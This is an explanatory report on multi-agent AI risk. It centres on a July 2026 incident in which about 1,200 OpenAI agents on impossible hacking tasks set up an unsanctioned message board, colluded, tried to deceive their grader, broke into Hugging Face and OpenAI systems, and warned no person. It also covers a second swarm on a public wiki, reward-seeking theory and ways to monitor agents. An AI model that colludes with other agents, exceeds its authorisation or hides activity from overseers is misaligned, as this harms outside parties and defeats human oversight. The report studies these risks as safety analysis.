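vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear there either (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026). So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, and the remaining question is which kinds of training do.

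### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common. Task variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an article built around a toy mathematical model, presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

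A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, and in 5 per cent of them it tries to guess what the grader will reward. Those 500 attempts all train the same skill, however many kinds of task there are. The other 9,500 are divided equally among the kinds of task, so each kind's own methods get 950 attempts if there are 10 kinds, but only 95 if there are 100. The calculation assumes that skill at guessing carries over completely between tasks and that the tasks' own methods don't carry over at all.

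*Physics of RL* has a more detailed model, in which each way of working improves with practice, training shifts attempts towards whichever works better, and skills carry over partly between similar tasks. Reward-seeking can then win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting rate multiplies the required variety by about the same factor (an approximate power law).

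The result holds only if thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as direct skills do. The article calls several of its simplifications unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task directly never helps a model that also thinks about the grader. Dropping that assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. Variety in tasks could equally favour harmless general skills such as arithmetic. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would score well in training, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

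### What changes in a group

Suppose a grading system has a flaw in one of 1,000 places, and each of 1,200 agents checks one place at random. Each agent has a 0.001 chance of finding the flaw. If the agents work alone, an average of 1.2 find it and benefit. If any agent that finds it tells the others, all 1,200 benefit whenever at least one finds it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 per cent.

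This calculation assumes that the agents search independently. Identical copies may all look in the same place, in which case the 1,200 are no more likely to find the flaw than one. Agents that communicate can divide the places among themselves and are then certain to find it.

| How the agents search | Chance that at least one finds the flaw | Average number that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, without sharing | 70% | 1.2 |
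| Independently, with sharing | 70% | 839 |
| All in the same place, with sharing | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| In different places, with sharing | 100% | 1,200 |

Real groups are likely to fall between these cases, because copies of one model behave similarly but not identically. Sharing also takes time, and some agents may ignore the message. Designers may notice 1,200 suspiciously perfect scores more easily than one and repair the flaw before most agents can use it.

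Agents can share a discovery through messages or files. The main real-world case is the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board. Training is also a form of sharing. When many copies of a model attempt a task and one cheats successfully, training adjusts the network that all later copies use, so each of them may be more likely to cheat, even if no copy sent a message to another.

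Once a group of agents has found an exploit, they can also divide the work of carrying it out. One agent might read the grading script, another might write a file that triggers the flaw, and a third might submit it. A reviewer who sees only one agent's transcript may find nothing suspicious in it.

Groups also change which agents have a reason to take risks. Suppose testing a suspected flaw has a 5 per cent chance of earning an agent 10 points and a 50 per cent chance of getting it shut down. An agent that expects another 8 points from honest work would gain 0.5 points on average from the test and lose 4. An agent that has already failed its task expects no more points, so it loses nothing by running the test. If it works alone, whatever it learns is lost when its run ends. In a group, it can leave the result for agents that still have something to lose. This only happens if the agent weighs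 its own future score or works towards a common one. A failed test may also alert the overseers to the flaw.

### Agents that grade one another

Companies that can't afford human reviewers may have agents review each other's work. A reward-seeking agent would then try to please the agents grading it.

Suppose two agents grade each other out of 10 and both do work that deserves a 6. If each gives the other a 10, both gain 4 points. This arrangement is more stable than the price collusion described earlier. A seller can earn more for a while by undercutting its rival, but an agent gains nothing by grading honestly again, because lowering the other agent's grade does not raise its own. The inflated grades can therefore last even if the agents give little weight to future rewards. Ranking the agents against each other would remove the incentive to be generous but give each agent a reason to grade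 the other unfairly low.

Spot checks can deter agents from inflating each other's grades. If a trusted reviewer checks 5 per cent of grades, the penalty for an inflated grade must exceed 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 points, or eight times the highest possible grade, to outweigh the 4 points gained in return. Checking half of the grades would lower that threshold to 8 points, but would lose much of the saving that made mutual grading attractive.

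Scores can rise without any bargain between agents. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9, and these ratings served as its reward. Training did not directly reward the model for rating generously, only for naming a valid number, but it could still favour answers that received high ratings, whatever their quality. The 60 runs produced very different outputs, from claims of human-like feelings to strings of hyphenated words. One answer included its own top mark, "a full Band 10/10."

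Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and the model is tiny. The model also tended to give high grades even before training. When asked to grade 248 of its own answers, it gave a single number for 71 of them, and 42 of those were 9s. Two different models that grade each other might correct some of this bias, but two copies of the same model would probably overrate the same kinds of answers.

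### What designers can do

One precaution is to give agents tasks they can complete. If a task is impossible, an agent can earn full marks only by cheating, so every full score in training reinforces cheating. Designers can check that a task is solvable by solving it once themselves. That works for programming exercises but not for research problems, where nobody knows yet whether a solution exists. An agent may also cheat on a solvable task when cheating is easier.

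Designers can also run the grader on a separate system that receives only finished work. This would keep the grading script away from the agents, which matters because the o3 snapshots often searched for it, in up to a third of runs on some tests. But a separate system doesn't correct flaws in the grading rule, and any feedback can reveal something about the hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

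Removing shared channels between graded agents would cut the average number that benefit in the example from 839 back to 1.2. This is practical for agents with separate tasks, but agents that work together need some way to communicate. Designers must also find the channels they didn't intend, such as shared folders or stores of downloaded software. A discovery can still spread through the network's weights as long as the agents' attempts feed into the same training run.

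Finally, agents need an acceptable way to report that a task is broken, and they need to earn points for doing so. Suppose a successful task earns 1 point and designers catch 60 per cent of cheating, which then earns nothing. Cheating on a broken task earns 0.4 points on average, so an honest report has to earn more than that. If agents succeed at 70 per cent of the solvable tasks, the report also has to earn less than 0.7 points, or they will score higher by declaring those tasks broken. A score of 0.5 would work. But if designers catch only 20 per cent of cheating, it earns 0.8 points on average, and no fixed score can be both above 0.8 and below 0.7. Designers would then have to reward only reports that a person has confirmed.

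Having many agents can make it more likely that at least one reports a flaw circulating among them. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is above 99.99 per cent. This again assumes the agents act independently, and copies of a model that is disinclined to report may all stay silent.

Some proposals address the agent's motives instead of the task. Inoculation prompting tells a model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable, so that it does not learn to see itself as defying its developers. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy that can have unwanted effects. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving a reward-seeking model the high scores it wants as long as its developers don't notice it doing anything dangerous. The model would then have less to gain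 by seizing control of its reward, but its incentive to behave safely would still depend on the developers' ability to detect unsafe behaviour. Penalising a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning can make detection harder, because the model may learn not to mention them.

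## How control was lost in the agent swarms of 2026

People can lose control of a group of agents quickly or slowly. In the fast case, the agents find one another, agree on a plan and act before anyone notices. In the slow case, people can see what is happening, but competition keeps it going, and removing any one agent would not stop it.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a slow loss of control in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In the essay's main story, companies hand more and more of their management to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and their production serves human needs less and less until it consumes resources that people need to live. One company dropping out would not stop this, because the others would take its business.

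People can lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose 90 per cent of an industry's output comes from firms where a person approves every major decision, and the rest from firms that leave those decisions to agents. If output grows by 5 per cent a year at the firms with human approval and by 25 per cent at the others, the firms with human approval will produce less than half of the total after 13 years, even if no firm changes its policy.

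The price collusion described earlier is a small example of the slow case, but nothing on the scale of Critch's story has happened. There is better evidence for the fast case, because in July 2026 OpenAI lost track of a large group of its agents for more than a week. The fullest outside account comes from Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research.

### A test with impossible tasks

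OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI did not intend them to contact one another. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the incident used an unreleased research model. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual cybersecurity filters.

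Many of the tasks were impossible, though nobody had planned this. A flaw in a program does not always give an attacker a way in, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved in the specified way. OpenAI later counted 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed.

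The discussions began on the evening of 8 July. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same internal service for software packages and left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

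Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the grader to disqualify them. Most of the activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face went into ways of deceiving this nonexistent check, a large-scale attempt at reward hijacking that could not have raised any agent's score.

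### How the agents organised themselves

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the second agent began to direct the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to other agents. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

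The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, or name itself the "owner" of a file that only it should change. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up how the team had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, received no reply, and went ahead.

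On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, which lets readers check that a set of messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys for checking their signatures and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

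It's hard to say how much this organisation achieved. Agents overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and drew confident conclusions from too little data. They never found a general way to pass the check they imagined. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even in a very long run, but they had no experiments with single agents for comparison.

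A clearer advantage of the group was that agents could run experiments for one another. Some experiments were likely to crash the agent that ran them or make its own task impossible to complete, so only other agents could use the results. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer was allowed to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to run an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. A third agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that the volunteer was already poisoned and that the result would "save hundreds". The volunteer apparently went ahead.

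Several volunteers reasoned like the agent described earlier that had no more points to lose. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments prepared to run it, then withdrew because it decided the danger to its own task was too great. But many agents also shared discoveries that had taken them effort and brought them no benefit, and their written reasoning often mentioned helping "peers" or "the collective". So concern for their own scores explains only part of what they did.

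### Why so many joined the attack

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for records that would show how the ExploitGym grader worked. On 11 July, after one agent found a way into the company's systems, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. By that afternoon, roughly 60 per cent of the traffic on the board was about the attack. About 700 agents took part in total.

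Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined the attack, though some took part only briefly. These agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began and were already working with the group, so the figure does not show how an agent new to the board would have responded. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the board.

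Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each one's reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
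| To obtain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| To see what was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the group had divided it up | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Agents could also restrain each other. When one asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied.

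More often, the group weakened such restraint. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because nobody had authorised it to touch Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, though the other agent had no more authority than it did.

No agent is known to have tried to warn a person. An automated search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to report and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the board were in charge.

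Nearly all of the agents were copies of one model reading the same messages, so their silence is closer to one decision than to 1,200 independent ones. It is weak evidence of what a different model would do, or of what these agents would have done with a clearly marked way to reach a person.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later, without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a group of research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced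 its involvement on 21 July.

### How investigators reconstructed the incident

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen, and had about 285 by the second visit. They then traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and realised that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and put the share at roughly 30 per cent. For the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts that it had selected with a simple text search, some of which the investigators already had.

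The final set contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators again picked 100 messages at random, and this time they could link 99 to an agent in the set. They estimate that the set covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts still had small gaps, and agents had also exchanged some files and messages outside the board.

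The transcripts did not give the time of each action. To rebuild the sequence, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for instance by checking the computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from the nearest remaining ones. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. Where an agent had rarely seen the time, an estimate could be hours off.

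Three people could not read this much material, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large part of the data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, when one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

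GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Some agents had altered parts of their own records, although every alteration the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages and the size of the group come from stored data and simple searches, so they are fairly secure. Findings about the agents' motives depend much more on an unreliable model's summaries of their reasoning. The finding that no person was warned falls in between, because an automated search can miss a rare case.

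### The warnings OpenAI had and what it changed

Agents had used a message board before the one of 8 July. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file, and other agents soon began doing the same. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents used the package service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new board within two days.

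The leaders who handled the failure in early July had not realised that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed and others that it failed to act on. People at OpenAI could still stop the agents once they decided to, but they failed at noticing the problem, telling the right colleagues and fixing its cause.

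OpenAI trains some models to share work with helper agents through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit of communicating over to tasks where that tool was unavailable. Serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, as did attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems. Such probing sometimes earned a reward when a task was broken.

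OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It reached this conclusion by examining behaviour it already knew about, so this is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar problem.

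In August, OpenAI announced that it now requires this monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. At the board's average pace, agents would post about 290 messages in that time. OpenAI wants the most serious alerts to shut down the activity automatically in future.

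OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. New graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training teaches agents to distrust instructions from agents that lack the authority to give them. The company temporarily paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

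### A second swarm on a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki, documenting about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites, mostly a little-used German-language wiki. The agents, which described themselves as OpenAI's, were answering timed questions that required looking things up online. They were apparently supposed only to read web pages, but they used the wiki to share answers and advice on avoiding their restrictions. The first successful post was on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June and almost stopped after 22 June. Visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI began the day before the posting stopped, so the researchers infer that the company found the posts and intervened. They believe this swarm was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They could see only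 the agents' posts, not their reasoning, so who ran the agents and what OpenAI knew remain inferences.

### A major warning or poor engineering

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, regards the Hugging Face incident as a major warning and possibly the last one this clear. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days, and some continued projects that others had begun. In her personal view, this was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company.

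Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a lasting "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs inside a company without people's knowledge. Such a group might disable monitoring and recruit newer models as the company hands more of its work to AI. The July agents made little effort to hide from people because they were trying to fool an automated grader. Agents that did try to hide might leave much less evidence. METR had already judged it plausible in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

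Other commentators blamed OpenAI's engineering. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that no agent had gone rogue, because ExploitGym systems are designed to break into computers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Alan Woodward, another computer scientist, told Scientific American that this was not a case of AI "running amok". A security specialist interviewed by The Stack criticised the weak isolation and the apparent lack of monitoring. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warned that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. All four responded to OpenAI's first announcement, before anyone outside the company knew how many agents were involved.

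The criticism continued after the full reports. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* is more specific, blaming OpenAI for turning off the models' safeguards, giving them tasks with no answer and no way to quit, and leaving them a route to the internet. The essay also objects to counting 1,200 agents as separate minds, when they were essentially one model run 1,200 times. There were two models, but the objection is sound, because hundreds of near-identical agents joining an attack is less surprising than hundreds of different ones joining.

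The critics explain well how the incident began. Impossible tasks dominated the board, and the agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a properly isolated network. OpenAI also found in its own preliminary experiments that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting.

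Poor engineering only partly explains what followed. It gave the agents an opportunity, but they also had to be inclined to use it, to risk their own runs for others and to continue after recognising that they were exceeding their instructions. The rise in unauthorised communication during training suggests that they had learned some of this behaviour before the July test. The wiki swarm may be further evidence of this, if its discoverers are right about its origin. Those agents also cooperated without permission, and their questions were hard to answer in the time allowed but apparently not impossible.

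Cotra's forecast goes further than this evidence supports. Nobody knows how far the July incident was from a takeover, so "more than halfway" is a personal impression. Two swarms that probably came from the same company are also not enough to establish a trend. The forecast will be hard to check, because a successful rogue deployment would go undetected.

Experiments could settle more of the dispute. Researchers could give the same models only solvable tasks, remove the message board, or provide a clear way to report problems, and then compare the results. They can't currently do this with the research model behind most of the incident because OpenAI has closed off access to it. Wijk and colleagues could not query it either.

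The outside researchers' agreement with OpenAI also left out the questions most central to the dispute: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the dates they covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May and the later break-in to its own network. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not obliged to make this much public and gave the researchers access voluntarily.

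## Reading messages, records and group patterns

The investigators of the July incident worked from stored text after the agents had stopped. An operator who wants to intervene in time has to understand the text while the agents are still writing it. Several methods can help, but they all depend on agents writing text that people can understand.

### How much people can read

The July agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files in five days, or 14,000 a day. At one minute each, reading one day's output would take 233 hours, or about 29 people working full time. The transcripts are much longer. If the 1,300 that the investigators collected average a million tokens each (about 750,000 words), one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish them.

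A small random sample is enough to notice something common. About 60 per cent of the July board's traffic concerned the attack on Hugging Face, so five messages picked at random would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one about it. Rare events take much more reading. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that occurs in one message in 1,000, a reader needs a random sample of about 3,000 messages, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. Ten minutes on the July board would therefore probably have shown a person what the group was doing, but not that a handful of agents had considered reporting it. OpenAI's leaders didn't know the board existed, so more readers would not have helped them.

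### AI readers and who checks them

Software can do most of the sorting. Suppose 14 of the day's 14,000 messages are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises about 152 alerts, of which about 13 are real. One person can check all the alerts in under three hours, but the classifier misses one or two harmful messages.

The operator knows these rates only if somebody measures them. One check is to read a random sample of the messages the classifier passed, but this works poorly for rare harms. If a person reads 300 such messages and finds nothing wrong, the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as 1 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level), or about 140 a day. Planting messages known to be harmful is quicker, but it covers only the kinds of harm the tester thought of.

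The July investigators found that AI summaries need checking too. Researchers have compared AI readers with human experts on the simpler task of labelling what went wrong in a failed run. Many use MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Its 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies the taxonomy, MAST's AI annotator matched the experts' labels 94 per cent of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. If both figures describe the same labels, chance alone would have produced about 74 per cent agreement. That is plausible because most kinds of failure are absent from most records, so annotators would often agree on "absent" by chance.

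AI readers are less consistent about why a run failed. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three models the same final responses and the correct answers, and the models still disagreed about the causes. Failed runs also often finished without an error message, and an operator can't find those runs by searching for errors.

Cemri and colleagues derived their categories from teams of agents that share a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that occur only when agents have different principals and private records. In one, an agent never discovers that another agent could have done the job. An investigator who sees only one side's records would have trouble finding such a failure, because nothing in those records looks wrong.

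### Maps of who influences whom

An interaction graph shows the connections between agents and leaves out most of what they write. Each agent is a point (a node), and each message or handover of work is an arrow (an edge) from one agent to another.

Suppose agent A assigns work to B and C, and each passes parts of it to three other agents. A has sent only two of the eight messages, but the work of all eight other agents traces back to it. Counting messages would make B and C each look more important than A. The main coordinator on the July board also influenced many agents indirectly, because those it instructed passed on parts of the work.

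An operator could use such a graph to decide which agents to stop first. But a central agent may be easy to replace, especially if the others are copies of it. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, outlasted its leading coordinators.

Sudden changes in a graph of the agents' contacts can alert people before anyone reads a message. An agent that usually contacts three others might start contacting sixty, or two groups with no previous links might begin to exchange files. The change in July would have been even easier to spot, because OpenAI did not intend the agents to contact one another at all. An accurate graph would have shown no connections on the afternoon of 8 July and dozens of connected agents by midnight.

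Anyone drawing that graph would have needed to know that a service for software packages could carry messages. A graph of the official channels would have had no edges, and neither would a graph of messages between the two bookselling programs. People can also read too much into an edge, because a message in a log doesn't show that the recipient used it.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

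When a team of agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent went wrong and when. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called Who&When, with 184 records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts looked for the decisive error in each record, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts needed 84 hours in total. If an agent had failed to find a fact on the web, for example, they had to visit the same pages to check whether it was there.

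Zhang and colleagues then gave the job to language models. Their best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and their best method for naming the step only 14.2 per cent. Later results are much better. The short records in the table average about 9 steps and the long ones about 29.

| Method | Source | Short records: right agent / right step | Long records: right agent / right step |
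|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Zhang and colleagues | 29% / 19% | 12% / 4% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole record at once | Zhang and colleagues | 51% / 14% | 53% / 4% |
| GPT-4o judges one step at a time | Zhang and colleagues | 26% / 15% | 33% / 9% |
| GPT-4o with a graph of how errors spread | Liao and colleagues | 67% / 50% | 74% / 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 67% / 51% | 82% / 36% |

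The graph in the fourth row comes from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). It connects two steps only if the later one used information from the earlier one, which avoids the problem of unread messages. The method follows the connections backwards from the wrong final answer, then goes forwards again to mark where an error entered, which steps passed it on, and where an agent corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep repeating a failed attempt. The two searches produce at most four suspect steps, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. When the model picked suspect steps without the graph or the loop search, its step accuracy on the long records fell from 33 to 19 per cent.

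Newer models do about as well without a graph. The last row comes from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. They apparently tested only 28 of the long records, so one record changes the result by 3.6 percentage points, and the small differences between the last two rows mean little. They also found that the internal activations of small open models often contain more information about the faulty step than the models' answers do.

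More complete records also help. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this prevents developers from reliably attributing the failure in at least 21 per cent of its cases. They collected 220 failures with complete records. An AI investigator found the faulty step 17 per cent of the time with only the agents' outputs and 30 per cent with the full record. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised this to 33 per cent.

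Experts often disagree about which steps are faulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 records. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16 per cent were marked by all three, and 56 per cent were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of how the agents should do the task. One expert may expect them to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code.

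In and colleagues conclude that models had scored badly because benchmarks accepted only one answer, not because they lacked the ability. When they scored models on ranking the steps by how many experts had marked them, the best model got 0.44 on the long records, compared with 0.13 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A mix of Claude and two OpenAI models reached 0.50, which suggests that different models notice different faults.

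That conclusion is only partly right. Step accuracy on Who&When's long records has risen from 9 per cent to 36 per cent, although the benchmark still accepts a single answer and its labels have not changed. The early models and methods must therefore have caused much of the low accuracy. The experts' disagreement still limits how high a meaningful score on such a benchmark can be.

Which agent gets blamed also depends on how a cause is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, fails to catch it. Who&When attributes the failure to the first agent because its mistake is the earliest one whose correction would have made the task succeed. Chen and colleagues blame the checker because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. A developer may want to fix both agents, but a contract that makes the responsible party pay has to specify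 one definition.

Some group failures have no decisive error. If the agent that started the July message board had not left its first note, another agent with an impossible task might well have done so, as agents had in May. Correcting any one agent's decision to join the attack would still have left hundreds of others taking part. Attribution works best for a team with separate roles and a single task, and an operator learns much less from applying it to a crowd of similar agents.

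Even for teams of agents, verdicts about which agent caused a failure are more useful combined than individually. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods often blamed the wrong agent in a particular record, but all of them correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall in one widely used system. A developer could rely on that total to decide what to repair first, but it would not be enough to decide who should pay for one failed task.

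### Patterns that no single agent shows

Some coordination among agents can't be seen in any single agent's record. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests for it using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much an observer learns about B from knowing A. The unit is the bit, the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

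Let X₁, X₂ and so on be what each agent does in the current round, let V be some measure of the whole group, such as the sum of its members' guesses, and let V′ be the same measure in the next round. For n agents, the score is

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)]

The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its next state. The bracket adds up how well each agent's action alone predicts that next state. If S is positive, the group's present state contains information about its future that the agents individually do not account for.

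For example, suppose two agents each choose red or blue in every round, and V is the number of agents that choose red. Each agent's choices look like coin flips, but the two choices always match in odd rounds and differ in even rounds. A count of 1 is therefore always followed by 0 or 2, and a count of 0 or 2 is always followed by 1. The current count provides one bit of information about the next count, while either agent's colour alone provides none, so S = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1.

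Now suppose the two agents alternate between red and blue in step with each other. Each agent's colour predicts the next count perfectly, so the formula subtracts the same information twice and gives S = 1 − (1 + 1) = −1, even though the agents are perfectly coordinated. A negative score therefore doesn't rule out coordination, which is a serious weakness for groups of near-identical copies. Riedl adds tests of pairs and triplets that avoid this double subtraction. The triplet test measures how much three agents together reveal about the group's next state beyond what the most informative pair reveals.

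Riedl tried these measures on groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better by taking different roles.

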